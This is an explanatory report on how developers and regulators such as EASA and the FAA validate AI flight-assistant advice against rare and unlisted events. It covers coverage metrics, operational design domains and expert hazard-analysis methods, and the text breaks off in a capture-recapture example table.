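# Scenario coverage for AI flight assistants: validating guidance against unanticipated events

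## AI flight assistants and the meaning of complete coverage

An AI flight assistant is software that uses machine learning to advise pilots during a flight, leaving the decisions to them. Some assistants search manuals, while others follow radio calls, monitor the aircraft's systems or present options for a decision. In 2025 and 2026, several developers demonstrated such assistants or tested them with professional pilots. Before an airline relies on an assistant, the developer has to show that its advice is sound in the situations crews will face, including rare ones. Pilots usually list those situations, and they can include only the ones they think of.

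### Phases, crew roles and checklists

Aviation divides a flight into phases, and CICTT's *Phase of Flight* (2013) defines the boundaries of each. CICTT is a joint team that the UN's civil aviation agency and a US-based safety group set up to standardise the terms in accident reports. Take-off runs from the moment the crew apply take-off power until the aircraft is 35 feet above the runway. Initial climb then lasts until the first prescribed power reduction or 1,000 feet, whichever comes first. The en-route phase includes the climb to cruising height, the cruise and the descent. Approach ends when the pilot begins to raise the nose for touchdown, and landing lasts until the aircraft leaves the runway or stops on it. The document also lists "emergency descent" as a phase, although it is at least as much an event, meaning something that calls for a response from the crew or the assistant, so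 the standard terms do not fully separate phases from events.

An airliner normally has two pilots, whose roles are defined in guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Much of what an assistant offers overlaps with the monitoring pilot's work, which is one reason developers also have single-pilot flights in mind.

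The FAA wants airlines to have a standard procedure for each crew member's tasks in every phase of flight and in "any reasonably anticipated abnormal, non-normal, or emergency situation". Normal procedures usually follow the order of the phases. The agency recommends grouping abnormal procedures by the condition that triggers them, such as smoke in the cockpit. Airlines put the abnormal and emergency procedures into checklists, which they collect in a quick reference handbook.

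Finding the right checklist is easy when a sensor detects the fault, because the wording of the alert normally matches the checklist's title. But most aircraft have no direct alert for a fuel leak, so the pilots must work out what is wrong and remember that a checklist exists. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, analysed 11 handbooks from North American airlines for NASA, covering five aircraft types. Each handbook had between 162 and 383 checklists, of which between 35 and 76 had no corresponding alert.

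### What current assistants do

An assistant can shorten that search. Stanford University engineers developed an iPad tool that scans checklists and manuals when a pilot notices an anomaly, such as a warning light, and returns guidance within seconds, according to Beach in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps with the decision. It organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty, but leaves the decision to the pilot, Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Skylar, by the flight-control developer Skyryse, monitors systems and traffic automatically and can enter an air traffic control instruction into the flight plan when the pilot swipes, according to AIN's *Skylar AI Assistant Will Help Simplify Pilots’ Tasks*.

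Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA, which helps pilots with different tasks in different phases of flight. In simulator trials at the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025), it tracked the pilots' radio exchanges during taxi and take-off and helped them with instructions and clearances. During the cruise, it supported their situational awareness and decision-making, and later it helped them prepare for arrival and landing.

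A tool that searches handbooks has the same gaps as the handbooks. If no checklist exists for an event, the search can at best return one for a similar event. A language model can also compose its own answer where the handbook has none, and the Stanford team worked at length to reduce the risk of invented or distorted information. A crew using a paper handbook would notice that the checklist was missing, but a fluent answer on a screen may keep them from noticing.

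### How an event drops out of both the design and the tests

When an AI flight assistant is built, pilots usually list the events they consider relevant, engineers write or train guidance for those events, and pilots judge the guidance against the same list. An event that nobody listed gets no guidance and no test, so the assistant can pass every test despite the omission. Unanticipated events are the events and combinations of events that nobody listed when building or judging the guidance. The validation problem is to say something credible about them before the aircraft encounters one.

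Airline handbooks give a fair idea of how omissions arise, because a similar group of people writes them. The FAA suggests that manufacturers, experienced pilots, training organisations and the regulator work on procedures together. Burian gives three likely reasons why a situation has no checklist. Engineers may have judged it extremely improbable, which in FAA guidance means a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The pilots may have to react too fast to read anything. Or the handbook's writers may have overlooked it.

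None of the 11 handbooks had a checklist for the loss of all hydraulic systems, and Burian thinks it highly likely that designers had classed the event as extremely improbable. If so, the event was not strictly unanticipated, but an assistant built on one of these handbooks would still have no guidance for it and probably would not have been tested on it.

Accidental omissions are harder to identify from outside. No handbook covered every main control surface that might jam, and only four had a checklist for runaway trim, in which the system that balances the controls moves uncommanded. Differences between aircraft might explain some of these gaps, but for several aircraft types, one airline's handbook had such a checklist and another's did not, which made Burian suspect that the writers had missed it. Her comparison required two lists for the same aircraft type. It could not reveal an event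 missing from both, and a developer with only one list cannot make the comparison.

### The table of phases and events

The right response to an event depends on when it happens, so a list of events is not enough. A more careful developer would make a table of events and phases of flight, and write guidance for each cell. The extract below comes from an invented, much simplified table.

| Event | Taxi to the runway | Initial climb | Cruise | Approach |
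|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Stop; tell air traffic control | Keep control and climb away; leave the checklist until later | Descend to a height the remaining engine can hold; choose an airport | Land on one engine, or climb away and prepare again |
| Smoke in the cabin | Stop; prepare to evacuate | Put on oxygen masks; return and land | Put on oxygen masks; divert to the nearest suitable airport | Land without delay; prepare to evacuate |
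| Runway change | Recalculate the take-off | (empty) | Plan the new arrival | Prepare again if time allows, or break off the approach |

Such a table shows some gaps that a plain list of events hides, where a checklist exists for an event but misses a phase of flight. The handbooks in Burian's study had checklists for the failure of both engines, but none took the pilots straight to the steps for an emergency landing or ditching if the failure happened close to the ground. Some checklists for a double hydraulic failure left out the possibility that the crew would have to abandon the approach and climb away.

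If the full table has nine phases (taxi out, take-off, initial climb, climb to cruise, cruise, descent, approach, landing and taxi in) and 50 events, it has 450 cells, which a patient team could work through. But real emergencies often involve more than one fault. Fifty events form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, or 11,025 cases across the nine phases. They also form 19,600 triples, or 176,400 cases. At ten minutes of simulator time per case, the pairs would take about 1,840 hours. The triples would take 29,400 hours, which is more than three years of running day and night.

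These figures leave out weather, traffic and timing, which are also part of a scenario, since a scenario is one or more events in a given phase, under stated conditions, unfolding over time. Including five kinds of weather and four moments within each phase would multiply every number by 20 and bring the triples to 3,528,000. Fifty events is also a modest list. Counting each checklist in the thickest of the handbooks as one event would give 658,377 cases for the pairs alone.

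Many of these cases need no separate test. If a passenger falls ill and a cabin light fails on the same flight, the crew can handle each problem as they would on its own. But somebody has to decide which events interact, and that takes the same kind of judgement as drawing up the list. The empty cell in the extract is an example. A change of runway just after take-off matters if an engine fails and the crew have to return and land, though it would otherwise seem irrelevant. Software can run simulated cases far faster than pilots can fly them, but someone must still decide what good advice would have been in each.

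Trials with pilots use far fewer scenarios. DLR used three flight situations and the Air Force test pilots flew two scenarios, because both teams wanted to learn how pilots work with an assistant and were not trying to cover every event it might encounter.

These counts include only events already in the table. A fifty-first event would add nine cells and 450 pairs, and no amount of work on the other fifty would reveal that it was missing.

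### Four properties that "complete coverage" can mean

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that tests or data have reached. When a developer reports complete coverage, a listener may interpret the claim in any of four ways, and an assistant can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Completeness of the tests means that testers have exercised every relevant combination inside the defined domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the European requirement that a developer show there are no critical gaps within the operational design domain, the ranges of conditions for which engineers designed the machine-learning component. Completeness of the definition is a separate matter, and means that the domain, or the event list, leaves out nothing that matters in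 real operation. To check this, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), expects subject-matter experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another, so this check is also limited to what experts think of.

An assistant can pass a test in all 450 cells, including engine failure in the initial climb, and still be untested on the loss of both engines at 600 feet. The pilots who wrote the list used "engine failure" to mean the failure of one engine, so their definition left that event out. If both engines fail, the assistant may well give advice for flying on one engine.

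Representativeness means that the data follow the distribution of conditions expected in operation. EASA assesses it separately from completeness, and the two can conflict. Suppose an engine fails just after take-off once in a million flights (an invented rate), and the developer tests the assistant on a representative sample of 10,000 airline flights. The expected number of such failures in the sample is 0.01, so the cell for that event is almost certainly empty.

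Filling every cell once has the opposite weakness. If the assistant passes 441 of 450 tests, it scores 98%, but the share of its advice that is good in service may differ. The nine failures might all concern runway changes, which crews meet often, or double faults of the electrical system, which most pilots never see. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, contrasting their own method, which requires tests to reach every relevant combination however unlikely, with a software-testing scheme that samples inputs according to how often they occur in use. Developers need the exhaustive approach to find rare dangers and the sample to estimate how often the assistant will go wrong on ordinary flights.

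An assistant can still behave incorrectly in a case that has been tested. Under the rule that Stefani and colleagues use, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls inside it, and they say coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. They refer to a model from software engineering in which a test exposes a fault only if the test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. With an assistant, the person watching must also recognise bad advice.

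The initial climb shows how these problems can arise within one cell of the table. It extends from 35 feet to as much as 1,000. Suppose the assistant is tested at 900 feet and brings up the engine-failure checklist. The assessor, who was asked whether it would find the right document, marks the answer correct. The table would show a tick at either height, but at 100 feet the same response could do harm. The FAA advises that checklist tasks another crew member could do should not distract the pilot flying from controlling the aircraft's path, and at 100 feet the crew have very little time to recover from a distraction.

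An assistant may also give sound advice in an event that nobody listed, as a good pilot can improvise. But the developer would have no test that demonstrates this, and an authority deciding whether to approve the assistant would need other grounds for its decision.

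## What regulators require and how an operating domain is defined

Aviation authorities have long approved systems that nobody could test in every situation. They limit how often a system may fail, based on how serious the failure would be, and examine how engineers designed and tested it. Part of that examination doesn't work for machine learning. EASA plans to replace that part with evidence about the training data and about a written description of the conditions in which the software will operate. This approach depends heavily on whether the description is complete.

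### How certification treats foreseeable failures

To certify a system for an airliner, engineers work out what would happen if each of its functions stopped or went wrong. They call every harmful outcome a failure condition and assign it to a severity class. The table gives the classes for large aeroplanes in simplified form. The frequency limits are orders of magnitude, and the assurance level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software involved.

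| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to do all their tasks reliably, or a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

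The limit for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the total equally among them means each condition may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The limit therefore depends on a guess about how many such conditions exist. If engineers find 100 and overlook ten more, nobody has calculated how often those ten occur, and the total for the aircraft could be well above what the regulators intended.

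Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails, but a software mistake has no comparable failure rate because the program repeats it whenever the same conditions arise. Authorities therefore rely on the software's assurance level. Engineers divide the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and they trace the code back to those requirements. They write tests from the requirements and, for more critical software, measure which parts of the code the tests have run. If some code never ran, they look for the reason. A test may be missing, or a programmer may have handled a case that nobody wrote into the requirements.

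A neural network gives no such clue because it performs almost the same calculations for every input. A single test can run all of its code, and no line of that code corresponds to a rule about what to do when both engines fail. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional methods "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) likewise warns that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for its parts.

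The older method also misses some omissions. If nobody wrote a requirement for an event and no programmer thought of it, there is no unexplained code to find. With a learned model, engineers lose the chance to catch even the omissions that unexplained code would have revealed in conventional software.

Severity is also hard to judge for an assistant. Engineers might class convincing but wrong advice after an engine failure as minor if they assume that the pilots will notice and ignore it, but they would have to class it as catastrophic if they assume that a pilot at 100 feet will follow it. This matters because EASA intends at first to accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components that contain nothing at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue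 that pilots will check the advice.

### EASA's levels of AI and its two domains

Separately from severity, EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the pilot makes every decision and takes every action, while the software either adds to what the pilot perceives (1A) or helps the pilot choose between options (1B). At Level 2, the software can select and carry out actions, but the pilot oversees it and can override it at any time. The division of tasks is fixed at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the pilot and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. At Level 3, the software has full authority, with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B). EASA's 2026 paper also describes a Level 0, for software that analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

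Most current assistants would fit Level 1. FOR-DEC AI, which compares options for the crew, looks like Level 1B. Skylar may belong in Level 2, because it enters an air traffic control instruction into the flight plan once the pilot swipes. Even a Level 1 assistant, which only gives advice, can cause harm, because pilots may act on that advice within seconds.

EASA proposes "learning assurance", a planned process for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on inputs that were not used in training. The developer first describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including some in which the AI does not work as expected. This description includes the operational domain (OD), the conditions, such as geography and weather, under which the whole system should work.

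The developer then refines the OD into the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component, a set of parameters and ranges that usually needs more detail than the OD. For an assistant that follows radio calls, the ODD might include microphone sensitivity, which few pilots would consider an operating condition.

EASA also lets developers make the ODD narrower than the OD by restricting it to the area where the model performs as required, and suggests that they could stop refining it once the model meets some of its performance requirements. This is sensible, since nobody should rely on a model where it works badly. But if an assistant gives poor advice after a double engine failure, its developer could remove that condition from the ODD and then truthfully report that the tests covered the entire ODD. The crew could still lose both engines, and would then need another source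 of help, or at least a warning that the model's advice no longer applied.

### What EASA asks for on completeness

The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, consists largely of numbered objectives. Most come with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. Several of the objectives concern completeness.

Under objective DA-04, the developer should set requirements for the data, including "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets". The developer decides what those requirements should be. A note adds that representativeness should account for differences among users, such as accents in language applications.

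Experts then review the ODD under objective DA-07. EASA asks for people with expertise in integrating the system into the aircraft and in developing the AI component. It does not mention pilots or controllers here, although they would be more likely to notice a missing condition from everyday flying.

EASA calls for a review of the data sets' completeness against the requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). Based on MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, the agency acknowledges that this takes extensive expert judgement and differs from case to case. Under means of compliance DM-07-2, data are representative if they have been "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space".

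The wording is awkward because strictly uniform sampling would give a double engine failure the same weight as a quiet cruise, whereas "the right distribution" suggests that conditions should appear as often as they do in operation. EASA probably means the latter, because it recommends standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, that compare a sample with an expected distribution. A developer can take that distribution from airline records for height or time of day, but no usable distribution exists for a combination of failures that has occurred twice or never. EASA also wants developers to decide what a method must achieve before they choose one, so that they do not pick a test just because their data pass it.

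Objective DM-08 applies late in development, when the model is already running on its intended hardware. The developer should "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets", which includes reassessing the ODD and verifying that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". By then the developer has seen where the model goes wrong, so this is a good time to find a missing parameter. But the objective does not specify what evidence would justify adding one, or what level is "necessary".

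Objective LM-16 comes closest to a measurable rule. To confirm that they have finished verifying the model, developers should evaluate its performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Objective IMP-12 applies the same rule to the finished component.

Tests that cover every pair of parameter values can still miss dangerous cases. Suppose the parameters include the number of working engines, the height and the surface below. The tests might include a double engine failure at low height over land, a double engine failure at cruising height over water, and a normal flight at low height over water. Together, these tests cover every pairing of "no working engines", "low height" and "water". But none covers an aircraft flying low over water with no working engines, when the crew would need advice on ditching.

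EASA looks beyond the ODD in one objective, LM-13. Under this objective, developers should test the model with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training and test data, and with "adversarial" cases that do not derive from the requirements. Of these objectives, LM-13 comes closest to testing for unanticipated events, but someone must still invent the cases or write a program to search for them.

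### Where the rules and standards stand

The concept paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it in the conditions for an individual certification project. In June 2026, the agency published a proposed third issue and invited comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposal adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge).

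*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, describes further changes. The proposal covers large language models and allows some use of off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical the application can be. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead. It describes the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. If the blog's account is right, the domain description matters even more, because any omission would weaken the evidence that replaces traceability.

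The post also reports that a developer could lower the required assurance level by one step by showing that the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. In the second issue, EASA had ruled out any such reduction for AI components. An assistant could qualify for the lower level by helping crews in common emergencies, even if it did nothing for rare ones. Its average effect on safety would be weak evidence of how good its advice is in an event that nobody had listed.

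EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it would apply to most flight assistants.

A second proposal is meant to fit these general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the affected regulations, which range from pilot licensing to airports. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that this proposal would follow in 2026. As of September 2026, it had not appeared, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal, which had closed in March, according to Ryan.

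In its roadmap, the US FAA says it wants to begin with lower-risk applications and work within existing rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The second issue of the EASA paper excludes models that continue to learn. The FAA also insists that AI "cannot be a copilot", because calling it one would blur the designer's responsibility for how it behaves.

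For now, developers propose their own methods and discuss them with the FAA, which acknowledges that uncertainty about which methods it will accept is a barrier to bringing products to market. According to the roadmap, engineers designed older collision-avoidance equipment around chosen scenarios, but the latest standard, ACAS X, uses weighted models of risk developed through machine learning. Engineers therefore don't have to write a response for each scenario, but they still have to decide which variables go into the model.

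Both agencies expect industry to supply much of the detail. EASA writes that industry standards should define ODD parameters, and one of the FAA's principles is to adopt such standards where appropriate. The main candidate is a document for machine learning in aircraft systems (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on it through a joint committee since 2019.

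The draft has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE invited comments on it in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Two companion reports, one with supporting information and one with worked use cases, are due in June 2027.

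### Writing the domain down

EASA prescribes no format or methodology for an OD or ODD, as Werner and colleagues pointed out in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), so developers currently have to choose their own method. Werner and colleagues offer one in a later paper, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The developer describes how the system will operate, defines the OD, breaks the system's task into functions and derives the ODD from the results. Tables record the parameters so that a reviewer can trace each step to the one before. The invented extract below applies the idea to an assistant that follows radio calls and advises on emergencies in a twin-engined airliner.

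| Condition for the whole system (OD) | Parameter for the AI component (ODD) | Range | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines working | Engines working | 0, 1 or 2 | (nothing) |
| Height | Height above the ground | 0 to 41,000 feet | Flight phase |
| Radio reception | Signal strength relative to noise | 5 to 40 decibels | Height |
| (none) | Microphone sensitivity | Within the maker's tolerance | (nothing) |

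Such a table would have exposed one of the gaps in the previous section, where pilots wrote "engine failure" but meant the failure of one engine. To give a range for the number of working engines, the developer has to decide whether to include zero. Tracing also helps, because a reviewer can see when an item in the OD, such as radio reception, has no counterpart in the ODD.

But the extract has no row for the controller's accent. An assistant trained mainly on American controllers might misunderstand an instruction in Lagos or Osaka even though every value in the table was within its range. Nothing in the table shows that a row is missing, because the omission affects both domains equally. Breaking the task into functions could help, because someone who reads "understand the controller" may think to ask how controllers differ, though the breakdown doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

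In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) define a component's operational design domain (ODD) starting from the data it will receive. They contrast this with self-driving cars, whose developers usually build the ODD from scenarios. They sort data into categories by position relative to the domain, and EASA asks developers to consider similar categories. Their approach may influence the coming standard, since Kaakai co-chairs the EUROCAE group.

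Two parameters, height and airspeed, can illustrate the categories. Nominal data lie well inside both ranges. In an edge case, one parameter has an extreme or rare value, such as the greatest permitted height. In a corner case, two or more parameters have such values at once. Some corner cases are infeasible. For example, an airliner cannot hold its landing speed at its greatest height. Developers can leave these cases out of the tests if they record the reason. An outlier lies outside at least one range.

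Sorting data like this draws attention to boundaries and rare combinations that a list of typical scenarios would miss. But a value can be an outlier only in a parameter the developer has listed. For example, an unfamiliar accent can't be an outlier if the developer hasn't defined a range for accents. At best, it might show up as what EASA calls a novelty, a term that in machine learning usually means genuine data unlike anything the developers have seen before.

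A developer can instead start with recordings from thousands of flights and define the domain around the conditions that occur in them. This can reveal ranges and dependencies that experts would have guessed wrongly, such as how radio noise changes with height, but it misses conditions too rare to appear in the recordings, such as a double engine failure.

Recordings can, however, provide indirect evidence of a missing parameter. Suppose the assistant mishears 2% of radio calls on average but 9% at one airport, with the same noise, microphones and speech speed. The table is missing something that differs at that airport, and an engineer who listens to the calls may soon recognise it as accent. This works only if the recordings include that airport and somebody compares error rates between airports instead of looking only at the average. A second team drawing up its own table without seeing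 the first might also find the omission, much as one airline's handbook exposed a gap in another's.

None of this defines when the domain is complete enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. EASA's paper of September 2026 still puts questions to authorities, such as whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and gives no figure for a satisfactory answer. The second issue of the EASA concept paper leaves acceptable levels for several of the measures used in training "to be defined and documented by the applicant".

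Even the rule about pairs allows very different amounts of testing. An ODD with ten parameters has 45 pairs. A developer who divides each range into three bands has to cover 405 combinations, while one who uses ten bands has to cover 4,500, and both could report that they had covered all pairs. A regulator could remove this difference by prescribing the bands. But if both developers forgot to include accent as a parameter, they would both miss its pairs with the other ten, which would add 90 combinations for the first developer and 1,000 for the second.

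## Expert judgement: which events pilots and safety analysts foresee

Both the event list and the review of the operating domain depend on what experts can think of. Engineers have several methods for drawing out what experts know, and a few researchers have measured how much the experts miss.

### From a pilot's experience to a list of events

The simplest method is the interview, in which an analyst asks pilots about flights that went wrong, or nearly did, and records each event, the phase of flight and the crew's response. In a focus group, several pilots discuss draft scenarios and correct each other. For *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of an assistant that helps crews divert to another airport, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) held a focus group with four pilots to check and refine the scenarios. Another 32 pilots then took part in the study. A focus group can readily spot an unrealistic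 scenario, but it is harder for the group to notice that an important one is missing.

Pilots also do many things without thinking and may not mention them in an interview. In cognitive work analysis, analysts divide the crew's work into functions and record what triggers each one, what information it requires and what should result. They describe the constraints on the work without specifying an exact sequence of actions, so the description can still apply when a crew has to change the usual order.

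Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, used this method in a NASA project called ARIAS. Engineers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International studied how to show that a system that takes over tasks from one of two pilots is safe. Such a system would have more authority than most current assistants, but its developers would need the same kind of list of events. The team began with three scenarios.

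| Phase | Situation | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Seattle to Phoenix at 35,000 feet | Nearby traffic, a blocked airspeed probe, icing |
| Approach | Descent towards Phoenix | Change to the opposite direction of landing |
| Emergency landing | No other airport within 25 miles | Co-pilot incapacitated |

The team then considered surprises that might occur in each scenario and named five kinds: a change of procedure due to weather, a runway change, a sensor failure, a failure in part of the automation, and a system fault. The list does not name engine failure or smoke, although "system fault" could cover many events.

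For the work analysis, Alves and colleagues interviewed one consulting pilot, with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. They analysed cruise, approach and emergency landing in depth but gave take-off only a quick overview. They call the resulting requirements a representative subset and say that a real system would need much more work. One pilot was enough for a research project, but a developer who consulted only one would have a list of events shaped by that pilot's experience, and a corporate pilot may never have had to plan an evacuation for 200 passengers.

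Engineers can also lose information when they turn a pilot's knowledge into rules. A sample requirement in the ARIAS report lists six conditions for abandoning an approach, such as an obstructed runway or a missing landing clearance. It sets "missed approach" to true if any of them holds and to false otherwise. The "otherwise" makes these the only reasons to abandon an approach, but a pilot would regard them as the usual ones and would also abandon it after a warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) ahead.

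### Finding hazards without starting from events

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the actions that people and machines take to control the aircraft. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that the method covers not only component failures but also accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

Analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the feedback each controller receives. Next, they consider four ways each control action in the diagram could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen, including why the pilot might think it reasonable at the time or the software might select it.

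The ARIAS team tried this on the landing gear. One hazard was that the gear might not be down before touchdown. If the pilots did not notice, the aircraft could crash or catch fire, and if they did, they might have to climb away and try again. A corresponding unsafe action was that the automated system failed to command the gear down in time. Looking for causes, the team considered that engineers might have trained the system to lower the gear only under certain conditions, that a failed sensor might hide those conditions, and that nobody had tested the sensor properly or trained the system for its failure. The analysis started from an ordinary command and led to a sensor failure on approach that a pilot might not have thought to list.

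The same four questions can apply to advice. The examples below, for an engine failure in the initial climb, are invented.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It gives no warning that the engine has failed |
| Harmful when given | It identifies the wrong engine |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brings up a long checklist at 100 feet |
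| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps advising a climb after the second engine has failed |

Analysts can use the questions to find further events, as in the last example, but they can ask them only about what they have put in the diagram. If they leave out the cabin crew, they may never consider what the assistant should do when a flight attendant reports smoke that no sensor has detected.

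Alves and colleagues stress that STPA depends on the analyst's skill, knowledge and judgement. They doubt it would find every hazard in a kind of system that nobody has operated. They also found that it gave little guidance on timing and other context, or on what happens when two intelligent controllers disagree. For example, a pilot who suspects a faulty sensor might move the gear lever one way while the software commands the opposite. The team recommended combining STPA with simulation, because analysts may not be able to list all such interactions.

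### How much analysts miss

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues tested how well analysts could predict pilots' mistakes. In SHERPA, analysts divide a task into small steps and go through a list of possible errors for each step, such as omitting a check. Eight engineering graduates learned the method and applied it to an automatic landing in a modern airliner. Separately, 46 pilots who flew that aircraft reported errors they had made or knew of. For example, 78% had turned the heading knob when they meant to change the speed.

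The pilots reported 57 types of error, and at least one analyst had predicted 52 of them, or 91%. When the analysts repeated the exercise four weeks later, each predicted between 42% and 94% of the reported errors. The analyst with the highest share also made 116 predictions that matched no reported error, compared with 27 for the analyst with the lowest.

There are reasons to be careful with the 91%. Harris and colleagues based much of the pilots' questionnaire on the same task breakdown they gave the analysts, so pilots were less likely to report errors outside it. The landing was also completely routine. Combining the predictions should have kept every false alarm, yet the pooled result includes only four, fewer than any individual made. The researchers must have counted pooled and individual predictions differently, which makes it hard to tell how much pooling helped.

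Other researchers have found that the method also affects how well analysts predict errors. The Human Error Template provides a checklist of 12 kinds of error, the last of which is "other". In *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*, 37 analysts studied a landing, and those using the template made more correct predictions than those using SHERPA or two other methods. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) also pooled predictions across analysts and methods in *Predicting pilot error*. The pooled predictions were more accurate than those from three of the methods alone but no better than those from the template, possibly because pooling adds false alarms as well as correct predictions.

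A false alarm in an event list usually does less harm than an omission. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with another method but that pooling their analyses significantly improved the results. Experts who reviewed the apparent false alarms concluded that these might be credible risks. A real danger can be missing from the records because it has not happened yet.

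That is a particular problem with rare events, which may have no record to check against. Researchers can instead compare two teams that worked separately. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares two contractors that competed to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours).

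Halfway through the project's assessment phase, one contractor had listed 45 hazards in the basic system and the other 33, but only 22 matched. Hazards that appeared on just one list included ordinary ones such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation. By the end of the phase, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, of which 35 matched. The contractors still disagreed about the severity of 12 of those 35. In two cases, one team rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic, although differences between the designs explained some of the disagreement.

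Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas, including one in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas also tested HAZOP, a widely used method in which a team considers how each part of a design might deviate from the designers' intent. It identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

### Estimating how many events are missing

Caseley and colleagues used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers tag and release some animals and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have tags, the first group was probably about half of the population.

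Suppose that one panel of pilots lists 40 events for an assistant, a second panel lists 35, and 28 events are on both lists. The second panel found 28 of the first panel's 40 events, or 70%. If it is equally good at finding other events, its 35 must be about 70% of the total:

35 ÷ 0.7 = 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

The panels together listed 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different events, so about three remain unlisted. Even under ideal conditions, chance could shift the estimate by a few events.

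A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the panels are independent and all events are equally easy to find. Pilots attend similar courses and practise many of the same emergencies in simulators, so both panels will tend to list the events covered in training and miss the others. In the invented example below, the panels produce the same lists as before, but 60 events exist.

| Events | Exist | First panel | Second panel | Both | Neither |
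|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 13 |

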